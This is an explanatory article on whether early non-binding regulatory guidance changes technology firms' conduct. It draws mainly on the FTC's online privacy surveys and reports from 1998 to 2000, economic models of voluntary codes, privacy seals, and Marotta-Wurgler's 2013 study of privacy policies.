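# Does early non-binding guidance from regulators change how technology firms behave?

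## What non-binding guidance is and how its effect can be judged

Non-binding guidance is advice that a regulator publishes on what firms should do. Courts will not enforce it by itself, and firms may ignore it without breaking any law. Regulators use it most readily when a technology is new. American officials responded to the commercial internet in the 1990s with workshops, reports and appeals for self-regulation, and AI companies have made voluntary safety promises to governments since 2023. It is hard to establish whether such advice works, because a firm that does what a regulator recommends may have had its own reasons for doing so.

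### The instruments

In the United States, Congress gives an agency the power to make binding rules of a certain kind. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then publishes the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. Once in effect, the rule has the force of law. Guidance generally has no legal effect of its own, and an agency can issue it without those steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress.

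The most formal kind of guidance is the policy statement, in which an agency tells the public how it intends to use its existing discretion, such as which cases it will pursue first. *Agency Guidance Through Policy Statements* (2017), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, advised agencies never to treat departure from such a statement as a reason in itself to act against anyone, and to give people a fair chance to argue for another lawful approach. A disclaimer does not settle whether guidance is binding. The Congressional Research Service contrasts two decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington on guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency. The court declined to review advice on mining permits, because state authorities could ignore it and the agency could not base an enforcement case on it. It did review guidance on air pollution monitoring, despite the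 standard disclaimer, because the guidance required state authorities to change companies' permit conditions.

A staff report sets out findings and recommended practices from an agency's employees, and it creates no legal duties. An early example about the internet is *Public Workshop on Consumer Privacy on the Global Information Infrastructure*, which Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff published in December 1996 after a two-day workshop with companies and privacy advocates. Staff can also give informal, non-binding interpretations of binding laws. In a July 1997 letter, for example, FTC staff advised that a website deceives parents if it collects a child's details for one stated purpose and also uses them, without clearly saying so, for another purpose that parents would care about.

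Regulators also ask industries to write their own rules, known as industry codes. In March 1998, the FTC published a notice inviting trade associations to submit their online privacy guidelines. A trade association can help enforce its code by making compliance a condition of membership, paying for outside audits or certifying the firms that comply. *Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998), the FTC's first online privacy report to Congress, describes a code without such a mechanism as "merely suggestive rather than prescriptive".

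A voluntary commitment is narrower. It is a public promise by a named company to a government, so outsiders can check it company by company, which is seldom possible with a code addressed to a whole trade. Breaking the commitment carries no penalty of its own, but a false public promise may still violate general laws against deceiving consumers.

### Why advice comes before rules

Officials often know too little about a new technology to write a good rule for it. In its July 1997 framework for electronic commerce, the Clinton White House said it would be hard to develop policy "both timely and appropriate" for electronic payment systems because they were changing so quickly. It preferred to watch payment experiments case by case. The Administrative Conference of the United States likewise considers policy statements generally better suited than rules to uncertain conditions.

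Rulemaking is also slow, and it is slower than usual at the FTC because Congress added special steps in 1975 for rules against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC must have reason to believe that a practice is "prevalent" before it begins a rulemaking, and it must then offer informal hearings with limited rights of cross-examination (FTC, 2025). Prevalence may be hard to show for a year-old practice that only a few companies have adopted. The White House officials of 1997 feared that internet regulations would be out of date by the time they were enacted, especially if they named particular technologies.

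They also worried that unnecessary regulation would reduce the supply of online products and raise their cost. Acting on this view, President Clinton instructed the executive branch that the private sector must lead and that the federal government should encourage industry self-regulation where appropriate (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

Regulators also sometimes give advice because they can do nothing else. Landesberg and colleagues acknowledged that the FTC generally had no authority to make firms adopt privacy policies. The effect of advice may fairly be compared with that of a rule if the regulator could have made one. Otherwise, the comparison is with giving no advice, and advice that achieves rather little may still have been worth giving.

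Agencies can issue guidance quickly and with few staff, but they can withdraw it just as quickly, and the public has less say in what it contains.

### The FTC, and notice and choice

Much of the evidence on early guidance concerns the FTC, which protects competition and consumers. Besides bringing cases, the FTC can publish reports and recommend laws to Congress. It can also order companies to answer written questions about their business for a study, even when it suspects no one of an offence. This power partly remedies the lack of knowledge that makes regulators cautious.

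The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers mainly through Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Both terms have settled meanings. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Some businesses, including banks, are outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

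Under these definitions, the FTC could act much more easily against a website that broke its published privacy policy than against one that collected the same data and promised nothing. The first internet privacy case was against the web-hosting company GeoCities. The FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes the charge that GeoCities had misrepresented why it was collecting personal details from adults and children. The company settled and came under a binding order to take steps that the FTC could only recommend to other firms, including posting a prominent privacy notice and obtaining parents' consent before collecting children's details.

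Other laws did little to fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Online Privacy Protection*, updated in January 2001, describes a patchwork of federal statutes covering such things as credit reports, cable subscriptions and video rentals, with no general privacy law for private companies. The FTC at first chose to encourage self-regulation, which it still called the "least intrusive and most efficient means" in its 1999 testimony, and did not ask Congress for a general online privacy law until 2000.

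What it wanted from websites were the fair information practices, a set of principles that go back to a 1973 report by the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. There are four:

- Notice: before collecting anything, a site tells people who is collecting their data, what it collects and how, what it will do with the data and who else will receive them.
- Choice: people can decide about uses beyond the transaction at hand, such as marketing by the site itself or the transfer of their details to other companies.
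- Access: people can see the data a company holds about them and challenge errors or gaps.
- Security: the company takes reasonable steps against loss and misuse, both managerial (limiting which employees can see the data) and technical (passwords, encryption).

The FTC treated enforcement as a fifth element, necessary to make the other four effective.

The first two became the core of the American approach, which is therefore called notice and choice. Firms state their data practices, and users decide whether to accept them. Companies and privacy advocates at the 1996 workshop could agree on both in principle but disagreed about defaults. Most industry representatives favoured opt-out, under which a company may use the data unless the person objects, while some advocates wanted opt-in, under which it may not until the person agrees. A firm could offer "choice" under either system, but the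 default would determine whether it could use the data of someone who did nothing.

Access and security were vaguer still. The FTC asked only for "reasonable" access, and it appointed a committee of 40 experts, company representatives and advocates to say what that meant. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reports that the members could not agree and instead presented four options. The broadest would let consumers see everything a company held about them, including what it had inferred. The narrowest covered only data used to grant or refuse a significant benefit, such as credit, and only if the gain in accuracy justified the cost. A company could meet the narrowest standard and fall far short of the broadest, so anyone judging whether firms followed guidance of this kind must first decide what counts as following it.

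### What counts as an effect

Guidance can change what firms write, what they do and what users experience, but a change in one does not guarantee a change in the next. For example, if a regulator recommends that shops let customers refuse marketing email, a shop may only add a sentence to its privacy policy, or it may also build a system that removes people from its mailing list. Customers notice a difference only if they find the option and the unwanted mail stops. The mail may continue if the shop has already passed their addresses to others.

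Written policies are by far the easiest of these to measure, since anyone can collect them and count what they contain. The FTC acknowledged that its own surveys of websites covered stated practices, not actual ones. A firm's actual practices can be worse or better than its stated ones. The committee on access and security agreed that protecting data matters more than announcing the protection, and a firm with excellent security and a one-line policy would score badly on any such count.

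Two ways of closing the distance between guidance and conduct on paper alone deserve names. Paper compliance means adopting the words or documents that a regulator asks for without the practice behind them. The FTC's case against Liberty Financial, which ran a website for young investors, shows the pattern: according to the complaint, the site promised to keep children's answers to a survey anonymous and in fact stored them in identifiable form. (Nothing in the case shows that the company made the promise because of guidance, only that words and practice can part in this way.)

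Routing around guidance is subtler than paper compliance, because the firm follows the letter of the advice, or moves outside its scope, while continuing the practice that worried the regulator. FTC staff found privacy policies that ruled out sharing data without the user's "consent", but the sites counted a pre-ticked box at the end of a registration form as consent. A firm can also promise not to share data with "third parties" and still pass it to its own affiliates. The FTC's power to act against deception works fairly well against paper compliance once someone discovers it, but less well against routing around, because the firm may not have lied outright.

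### What would have happened anyway

Even when a firm really changes its practices, the regulator's guidance may not have caused the change. Suppose a cloud storage firm starts encrypting its customers' files because its largest customers have threatened to leave if it doesn't. If a regulator recommended encryption some months earlier, the firm will appear to have followed that advice, even though it would have encrypted the files anyway.

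The effect of guidance is the difference between what firms did and what they would have done without it (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe. Suppose 60 of 100 storage firms encrypt files before the guidance appears and 80 do a year later. If customer pressure alone would have raised the number to 75, the guidance accounts for five firms, not 20. A before-and-after comparison can also understate the effect. If rising costs would have cut the number to 50 without the guidance, but it stayed at 60, the guidance would seem to have failed even though it kept ten firms encrypting.

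The effect of early guidance is especially hard to isolate for two reasons. First, regulators tend to recommend what the better firms already do. When the FTC advised websites to offer a short summary of their privacy practices alongside the details, it called this "consistent with the existing practices of many Web sites". If good practice was already spreading, a later survey would find more of it with or without the advice. Second, regulators usually issue guidance alongside other measures. In 1998 the FTC urged websites to regulate themselves, warned that the government might need more authority if they did not, and announced the GeoCities case. Firms that improved their conduct the following year could have been responding to any of these, or to customers who had begun to worry about privacy.

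A claim that guidance changed conduct therefore needs both evidence of a difference in practice that someone outside the firm can see or test and good grounds for thinking that the difference would not have come about anyway. Few sources supply both. Economic theory can identify when a firm would gain by following advice, but not whether any firm did. Counts of company documents cover hundreds of firms at once, but only measure what those firms wrote. Researchers can test conduct directly by posing as customers or recording the data that an app sends out, though a single round of testing doesn't establish what caused the conduct. Studies with a comparison group give the best estimate of what would have happened without the guidance, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Interviews can reveal motives that no outside test would detect, but they rely on people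 with an interest in the answer. Case histories can establish the order of events, but not how typical the case was.

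## Why a firm would follow advice it is free to ignore

Following a regulator's advice usually costs a firm money. It may have to pay engineers to build an opt-out system, or give up income from selling customer data. Economists have studied when firms accept such costs voluntarily, mostly by looking at factories that cut pollution more than the law required. One of their main explanations is that the firms expected a stricter law if they did nothing.

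### The threat of a law

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) presents the simplest model. A regulator offers a polluting firm an agreement, and legislation may follow if the two sides fail to agree. In this model, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, and the firm will generally agree to do more when legislation is more likely.

Firms can also prevent a law without bargaining with anyone. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, assume that people harmed by pollution must spend money on organising and lobbying to win a law. If firms clean up somewhat on their own, the remaining gain from a law may not be worth that expense, in which case people don't lobby for one. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, apply similar reasoning to the regulator,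 who must put effort into getting a bill through the legislature. Once a firm has begun to clean up, the regulator has less to gain from the bill and tries less hard to pass it.

The same reasoning applies to an industry code that a regulator has asked for. In simplified form, a firm gains from the code if

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

where

- *c* is what the code costs the firm,
- *L* is what the law would cost the firm,
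- *p*₀ is the probability of the law without the code, and
- *p*₁ is the probability of the law with the code.

In an invented industry of ten equal firms, a proposed law would cost each firm $10 million and has a 40% chance of passing. A code would cost each firm $2 million and reduce that chance to 15%. The code lowers each firm's expected cost from the law by 25% of $10 million, or $2.5 million, which is more than the code costs, so the industry adopts it. A few years later, legislators have lost interest, and the law has a 20% chance of passing without the code and a 10% chance with it. The code now saves each firm an expected $1 million but still costs $2 million, so the industry drops it, although the harm that worried the regulator may be as bad as ever.

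A stronger threat of legislation doesn't always make firms more likely to follow a code, because they also need to believe that following it can change the outcome. If the law had a 90% chance without the code and an 80% chance with it, the code would again save only $1 million. Maxwell and colleagues reach a similar result. When the public can organise very easily, firms may have to do so much to keep it out of politics that they prefer to do nothing and fight the law.

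Firms would accept a more expensive code if doing so guaranteed that no law would follow. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator gives up the law in return for a voluntary agreement, so *p*₁ is zero. At the original 40% threat, each firm in the example would then accept a code costing up to $4 million. Guidance seldom comes with such a guarantee, since an agency cannot stop the legislature from acting later.

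American industry provides some evidence for the threat model. Releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required the cuts. Maxwell and colleagues found that releases were lower, relative to industrial output, in states where a larger share of residents belonged to two large conservation groups. They treated membership as a sign that regulation was more likely, and allowed for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. But conservation groups also sue companies and embarrass them in public, so the comparison cannot separate fear of regulation from fear of activists.

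The model also assumes that voluntary action makes a law less likely. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. These results support the assumption, although the experiments measured what people wanted, not whether a law passed.

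### Free riding

All ten firms in the example benefit from a lower chance of the law, including any that refuse to pay for the code. Suppose each firm contributes equally to the reduction of 25 percentage points. If one firm leaves, the chance of the law rises from 15% to 17.5%. That firm saves $2 million and loses about $0.25 million in expectation, while the other nine together lose $2.25 million. Every firm has the same incentive to leave, but if they all do, each faces an expected cost of $4 million, compared with $3.5 million under the code (the $2 million cost plus a 15% chance of the law).

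The calculation changes if a firm knows that its own refusal would bring the threat back. Suppose legislators will hold off only if at least eight of the ten firms sign. If exactly eight sign, a firm that left would save $2 million but lose $2.5 million, so all eight stay and the other two pay nothing.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, work through a case of this kind with two identical firms. The regulator sets a limit for their combined emissions and will tax both if they exceed it. If the firms share the cut equally, each earns $96. This arrangement is unstable because either firm could stop cutting and earn $100, leaving its competitor to make the whole cut and earn $84. The competitor would still make the cut, since the tax would reduce its profit to $64, and the industry would meet the target.

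A code can survive free riding if the regulator sets a clear target and firms believe the threat of legislation, but much guidance has no such target. When the FTC asked websites for "reasonable" access and security, no single website had much reason to think that its own refusal would lead to a law. Still, voluntary programmes have been found to weaken demand for regulation most when every company joins, which gives a large firm some reason to worry about being the last one outside.

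A firm that joins a voluntary agreement may also fail to comply with it. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, point out that earlier models mostly assumed compliance. In their own model, members pay an independent enforcer to monitor them and penalise violations. This expense prevents some agreements from forming. Those that do form have more members than they would if enforcement were free.

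### Promises that a regulator can enforce

The FTC can act against false promises, as it did against GeoCities, and this makes a published privacy policy more believable. It also gives firms a reason to promise as little as possible, in the vaguest words that will satisfy the regulator.

Two apps might both keep location data for 60 days, one under a policy of deleting it after 30 days and the other under a policy of keeping it "only as long as necessary". A single 45-day-old record would prove the first policy false, while the second company could defend almost any period. Both companies treat their users the same way, but only the one with the clearer policy has an obvious legal problem, so its lawyers will probably advise it to adopt the vaguer wording.

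Even when the FTC wins a deception case, the company may be able to keep the practice and drop the promise. Cooper (2023), in *Does Privacy Want to Unravel?*, gives the example of an app that tracks its users after implying that it does not. The FTC can order the company to stop misleading people, but not to stop tracking them. Two FTC commissioners made this point when they dissented from the agency's 2015 order against Nomi Technologies, a company that tracked shoppers through their phones. To forbid the tracking, the FTC would have to show that it was unfair, which is harder because injuries to privacy are often subjective.

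Penalties are also uneven. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement about privacy, but a company that breaks an earlier settlement can face a penalty of more than $44,000 per violation. Facebook's penalty came to $5 billion in 2019. Cooper would let the FTC impose penalties large enough to deter deception, but would have it signal that it would seldom seek money from companies that try in good faith to explain their data practices simply. Without that leniency, heavier penalties might well lead companies to write even vaguer policies.

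Customers could counteract this by distrusting vague firms, but they may not. In an experiment that Cooper cites, sellers of middling-quality products tended to describe them obscurely because they correctly expected buyers not to hold it against them.

### Codes that attract the wrong firms

A code or seal can change who looks trustworthy without changing how anyone behaves. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, shows how this could happen. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the code recommended more than 100 management practices but set no pollution level that members had to meet. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress.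 The association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

A code like this gives a company with a poor record a reason to join, because membership makes it look like its cleaner competitors, a problem economists call adverse selection. Membership also offers some protection after an accident, since the company can argue that it followed accepted practice. Once a company has joined, it can neglect what the code requires and still keep the benefits, which is known as moral hazard. Both problems arise only when outsiders cannot see what members do.

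Privacy seals raise the same difficulty. A seal is a badge that a website displays to show that a certifying organisation has approved it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, shows that a seal is useful to customers only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 websites are honest. Only 20 of the honest sites buy a seal, because most are already well known. Of the 20 dishonest sites, 15 buy one, because visitors would otherwise be wary of them. Then 20 of the 35 sites with the seal are honest (57%), compared with 60 of the 65 without it (92%), so a customer would do better to choose a site without the seal.

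Edelman suggests that such seals survive because some customers never work this out and others do so slowly. If the first members are reputable, less trustworthy ones that join later can benefit from the seal's reputation for some time. He also found that websites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. TRUSTe (2006) had disputed this when an earlier version of his study appeared.

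### Reasons that need no threat

Following a code can bring a firm extra sales or lower costs. If these benefits are worth *b*, the net cost of following the code is *c* − *b*. Benefits that only members receive also discourage free riding. In the ten-firm example, a firm that earned an extra $1.8 million by following the code would save $2 million by leaving, but it would lose the $1.8 million and about $0.25 million more, a total of about $2.05 million.

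Customers are the most obvious source of such a benefit. If they care about privacy, the firm with the best practices has a reason to advertise them. The second-best firm must then do the same, or customers will assume it is no better than the rest, and so on down to the worst firm. Economists call this unraveling. Something similar happened with breakfast cereal. Once US authorities allowed companies to advertise the health benefits of fibre, people bought more high-fibre cereal and companies introduced new kinds.

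Cooper finds much less of it in privacy. Customers have to want privacy enough to change what they buy, and they have to believe a firm's privacy claims, which they can seldom check. The search engine DuckDuckGo increased its advertising by more than 80% in recent years, with privacy as its main selling point, but its share of the US market stayed at about 2.5%. People may care little about privacy in search, or they may value other features of Google more. Either way, competitors had little commercial reason to follow DuckDuckGo's example.

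A firm may also want to protect its reputation with the public, its competitors and its own staff. King and Lenox describe meetings where chemical executives could put pressure on lagging companies, and where a poor comparison was embarrassing even in private. They also report other scholars' view that a code can gradually change what managers regard as normal. Agencies sometimes add rewards. Innes and Sam (2008) note that one voluntary programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency offered its members less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits.

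Finally, a firm can learn from guidance what to do. A small company may be willing to protect its customers' data but not know which measures are reasonable, and a published list saves it the work of finding out. Unlike a firm responding to its customers, it might have done nothing without the guidance, so the guidance can have an effect even when no law is expected. Responsible Care worked partly in this way, through workshops where companies exchanged methods. Firms can also learn from guidance what the regulator is likely to regard as illegal. The FTC's reports and settlements indicate which data practices it considers unfair or deceptive, though Cooper points out that the force of this advice depends on how seriously courts would take the agency's legal theories.

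### Predictions

If the threat model is right, firms should adopt the cheapest parts of a regulator's advice first, and they may stop there. Suppose the $2 million code consists of a published notice costing $0.1 million and a limit on selling data costing $1.9 million. If the notice alone cuts the chance of a law from 40% to 25%, it saves each firm $1.5 million. Adding the limit cuts the chance to 15%, which saves another $1 million, less than the limit costs. So the firms will publish the notice and keep selling data as before, even though the whole code would have been worth adopting if the only alternative were to adopt none of it. The effect should be strongest where legislators can easily count notices but cannot easily see what happens to the data.

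If the threat model is right, codes will also weaken as the threat of a law fades. Firms will first abandon the parts that cost them money every year, such as a limit on data sales. An opt-out system may survive because the firm has already paid to build it. If a costly code stayed in force for years after legislators had lost interest, that would count against the model and suggest that firms were following the code because of customers, reputation or habit.

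Outside checks should affect both which firms join a code and how members behave. Andrew King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) lists clear and impartial evaluation among the features of effective programmes and notes that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. But checks cost money, and firms that intend to comply will accept them more readily than firms that do not. A code with outside checks may therefore start with members more inclined to comply, and anyone comparing it with unchecked codes has to allow for this before attributing any difference in conduct to the checks.

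## What firms wrote in privacy notices, compared with FTC guidance

Surveys of websites' privacy notices, which began in 1998, show that the share of sites writing something about privacy rose very quickly, but far fewer covered everything the FTC had asked for.

### The surveys of 1998 to 2000

FTC staff examined commercial websites in 1998 and again in early 2000. In 1999, Mary Culnan of Georgetown University surveyed a random sample of 361 sites and, separately, the 100 busiest sites. The FTC compared the results in its 2000 report to Congress.

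| Share of sites with | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any privacy disclosure (random sample) | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| A privacy policy (random sample) | – | 44% | 62% |
| Something on all four fair information practices (random sample) | – | 10% | 20% |
| Any privacy disclosure (busiest sites) | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| A privacy policy (busiest sites) | – | 81% | 97% |
| Something on all four fair information practices (busiest sites) | – | 22% | 42% |

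FTC staff counted even a single sentence, such as "This is a secure order form", as a disclosure, whereas a privacy policy had to describe the site's practices in one place. Nearly every site had something to disclose, since 92% of the random sample in 1998 and 97% in 2000 collected personal details.

The biggest change in the table, from 14% to 66%, is the hardest to interpret because the two figures describe very different parts of the web. In 1998, FTC staff drew their sample from a list of more than 225,000 commercial sites, while Culnan drew hers from the 7,500 busiest. The FTC acknowledged in an endnote that this might account for some of the increase. The figures for the busiest sites, which rose from 71% to 93%, are a better guide because they cover roughly the same kind of site each year.

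The random samples of 1999 and 2000 are easier to compare because both came from the busier part of the web. The 2000 sample consisted of 335 sites, drawn from more than 5,600 with at least 39,000 visitors a month. The rise from 66% to 88% is therefore probably real.

The doubling from 10% to 20% is harder to interpret because the FTC had changed the scoring. Culnan gave a site credit for a practice if the site mentioned any element of that practice. In 2000, a site earned credit for notice only if it had a privacy policy that covered what data it collected, how it used them and whether it disclosed them to others. To earn credit for choice, it had to let people decide about both marketing by the site and transfers of their data to other companies. Under rules close to Culnan's, 25% of the 2000 random sample and 57% of the busiest sites would have passed on all four practices.

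The 2000 scoring was otherwise lenient. Staff asked only whether a statement was true of "at least some" of the data. A site could earn credit for access by letting people update an email address, and for security by including one general sentence about protecting data. Even so, only 55% of the sites that collected personal details passed on notice, 50% on choice, 43% on access and 55% on security. Only 41% passed on both notice and choice.

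The total for all four practices depends heavily on such decisions. It rises to 27% if either kind of choice is enough, and falls to 11% if access means people can both see their data and have it corrected or deleted. Staff also found self-contradictory policies. One site promised not to sell or rent user information "to anyone" and then listed business partners and sponsors that might receive it.

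The 2000 survey included one small test of conduct. Staff recorded whether any outside company tried to place a cookie, a small file that allows a server to recognise a visitor's computer. This happened at 57% of sites in the random sample, and only 22% of those sites told visitors that it might. Among the busiest sites, 78% allowed such cookies and 51% of those disclosed them. So when staff could compare a site's text with something that actually happened during a visit, they often found a gap. (Whether an advertising opt-out worked was another matter, which nobody could learn from the text.)

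### The request for a law

In May 2000, the FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law that would require consumer websites to follow all four practices and give an agency the power to write detailed rules. A year earlier, a majority had preferred to give self-regulation more time.

The majority relied mainly on the survey. It considered 20% and 41% far too low after several years of encouragement, and thought industry efforts alone could not bring the other sites up to the leaders' standard. It also thought enforcement was missing, because only about 8% of the random sample displayed a privacy seal, although 45% of the busiest sites did. It also cited polls in which 92% of consumers were concerned about misuse of their data online, and an estimate that such concerns had cost online shops $2.8 billion in sales in 1999.

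Commissioner Orson Swindle disagreed with almost all of this. His *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the comparison between 10% and 20% "bogus" because the scoring had changed. He was right that it understated the improvement, though the FTC had given the 25% figure in an endnote. The correction does little to strengthen the case for self-regulation, since three quarters of the sites still failed a fairly generous test.

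Swindle's stronger objection was that a site could do what the FTC considered reasonable and still fail the test, because the majority had conceded that "reasonable" access might in some cases mean no access at all. He preferred to look at each practice separately, and by that measure 82% of sites in the random sample offered at least one kind of choice. He also objected that the survey measured statements, not conduct.

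He also thought the majority had ignored most of what industry was doing. The Direct Marketing Association required companies, as a condition of membership, to let customers opt out of having their data exchanged. More than 2,000 members had signed up, and fewer than 1% had refused. IBM, Microsoft, Disney and other large advertisers had promised to spend money only with partners that posted good privacy policies.

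Those advertisers make it harder to credit the FTC with the rise in privacy policies. A news site might have posted one because it feared a law, or because it wanted to keep IBM's advertising. IBM may itself have acted to discourage Congress from legislating, in which case the FTC still deserves some of the credit. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations by counting policies.

Swindle objected mainly that the majority had not weighed the costs of a law against its benefits. He was particularly scornful of a forecast, quoted in the FTC's report, that privacy fears could cost online shops $18 billion by 2002. The forecast assumed that industry would do nothing, which the survey had already disproved, and that the government would pass a law, which would confirm people's fears.

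Commissioner Thomas Leary, dissenting in part, argued in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (FTC, 2000) that Congress should generally require only clear notice, from offline businesses as well as online ones. Informed customers could then choose the privacy they wanted. As a precedent, he cited the FTC's guides on environmental advertising, which advised companies on how to use words such as "recyclable" without misleading anyone. Commenters later told the FTC that the guides had encouraged manufacturers to improve their products. If so, guidance about wording also changed practice, though the evidence is commenters' reports and not a measurement.

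Leary also said that the FTC's surveys had "undoubtedly spurred industry attention" to privacy. If so, the surveys added to the pressure on firms as well as measuring its effect. A company that knew FTC staff would soon count privacy policies had a good reason to post one, but less reason to worry about details the staff would not score.

### Privacy policies in 2013

Congress did not pass the general law the FTC wanted, and federal law still did not require websites to post a privacy policy. Almost all commercial sites eventually posted one anyway.

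State law may explain much of this later growth. California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 requires websites that collect personally identifiable information to post a conspicuous privacy policy. The policy must cover, among other things, the types of information collected and the types of third parties that receive it. Nearly all national websites have Californian visitors, so the law could easily have led sites across the country to post policies. It cannot explain why 62% of busy sites already had a policy in 2000. It also requires less than the FTC recommends, so it does not account for everything firms wrote.

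Marotta-Wurgler (2016), in *Understanding Privacy Policies*, examined the contents of 261 privacy policies from markets where people often share personal or sensitive information: adult sites, cloud computing, dating, gaming, news and reviews, social networks and message boards. The firms ranged from Google and Facebook to very obscure sites. She collected most of the policies in June 2013, and those of the 17 adult sites in August 2015.

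She and her research assistants then checked each policy for 49 terms, such as a statement of how long the firm keeps data. Every term came from at least one of five sets of guidelines, including those the FTC issued in 2000 and 2012. Two law students coded each policy by hand. Their agreement, corrected for chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.64 to 0.88 after the team discussed the unclear passages. The team gave no credit for a promise that was taken back later in the same policy.

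The FTC's 2012 guidelines account for 27 of the 49 terms. The average policy complied with 39% of those 27, and only one policy, from an adult site, complied with at least 80%. The FTC had also asked for shorter policies, but the average policy was 2,176 words long, and only 22% of firms offered a short summary.

Of the 261 policies, 192 (74%) met at least half of the 2000 guidelines, but only 66 (25%) met at least half of the 2012 ones. Marotta-Wurgler scored the same policies against both lists, so the difference does not show that firms had become worse. The 2012 list includes more protections that cost money, so a firm that had followed the old advice and then changed nothing would have scored lower on the new list. The 74% also does not show great progress since the FTC's own survey, in which 20% passed, because a policy could meet half of the terms and still omit one of the four practices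 entirely.

### Cheap terms and costly terms

Firms mostly included the terms that cost them little. In Marotta-Wurgler's sample, 94% gave contact details for questions about privacy, and the great majority disclosed that they collected contact details and browsing behaviour. Firms were much less willing to accept limits on what they did with the data:

- 26% asked people to opt in before sharing their information, and another 7% let them opt out.
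- 13% reported periodic reviews of their data protection.
- 8% reported having contracts that limited how third parties could use the data.
- 6% stated how long they kept data.
- 1% described how they disposed of data they no longer used.

As the threat model predicts, firms adopt only the easiest parts of the advice. But some of these terms, such as a stated period for keeping data, are risky for firms only because they give the FTC a promise to enforce. Marotta-Wurgler similarly notes that firms may take reasonable security precautions but leave them out of the policy to avoid liability. The low figures therefore include both firms that did nothing and firms that acted without disclosing it.

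Privacy policies matched the FTC's guidance much more closely in some markets than in others, in ways that fit what customers probably wanted. *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2016) compares markets using a slightly smaller sample of 249 policies. Adult sites met 68% of the FTC's 2012 terms on notice, while no other market reached 50%. They also met 68% of the terms on sharing data, compared with 17% to 43% in other markets. Their policies were about 800 words shorter than average, partly because they had less data collection and sharing to describe.

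Cloud computing firms did best on security, which is important to people who store files with them. In the sample of 261, 43% of cloud firms reported periodic reviews of their data protection, more than three times the overall rate. Gaming sites, whose users may have less sensitive information to protect, did worst on data sharing.

Marotta-Wurgler concludes that customers shaped the policies at least as much as the guidelines did. The FTC's choice of cases does not seem to explain the pattern, because the agency had mostly pursued large firms and data breaches rather than singling out adult sites or cloud companies. Still, she inferred customers' influence from differences between markets, and the sample included only 17 adult sites. A sudden change in what customers wanted in only one market would have allowed a better test, but she knew of none.

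Customers hardly ever read privacy notices, so it is a little strange that they would influence them. Marotta-Wurgler cites research in which only about one consumer in a thousand read a software licence. Perhaps users of adult sites are unusually careful, or perhaps the sites' operators know how quickly they would lose customers after a leak, and so avoid sharing data whether or not anyone reads the policy. In either case, a firm could comply with much of the FTC's advice without having taken any notice of it.

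### The test around 2012

The FTC's change of guidelines let Marotta-Wurgler look for the influence of the advice itself. If firms revised their policies to follow the FTC, policies revised after 2012 should contain more of the newly recommended terms than older policies do, with no similar increase in terms the FTC had dropped. If both kinds of term had increased equally, a general trend towards longer or more careful policies would be the more likely explanation.

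She divided the terms into three groups:

- 7 terms were new in 2012.
- 15 terms appeared in the 2000 guidelines but not in the 2012 ones.
- 16 terms appeared in both.

She left out four more terms because the FTC had changed what counted as compliance. She also excluded policies last revised in 2012, which left 125 with a known revision date. She compared those revised after 2012 with those last revised before 2012, allowing for differences between markets and for characteristics of the firms and their policies.

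The later policies' compliance rate was 5.3 percentage points lower for the new terms, 0.2 points lower for the dropped terms and 4.3 points lower for the unchanged ones, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For the new terms, a rough 95% range runs from about 14 points lower to 4 points higher, and 4 points is less than a third of one term out of seven. If the guidelines had produced a large improvement in what firms wrote, it should normally have shown up in this comparison.

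The comparison of revised and unrevised policies might not have shown an improvement even if there was one, because Marotta-Wurgler had only one dated copy of each policy and could not see what the revised ones had contained before. Suppose the firms with weak policies revised them and went from one new term to two, while the firms that left their policies alone had two all along. The comparison would show no difference, even though every revised policy had improved.

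She thinks the opposite bias is more likely. Firms that revise a policy because it is outdated would presumably bring it into reasonable compliance, which should make the later group look better. That is plausible, but it assumes that firms revised their policies because of the FTC's guidelines. Many probably revised them because they had launched a product or changed owners.

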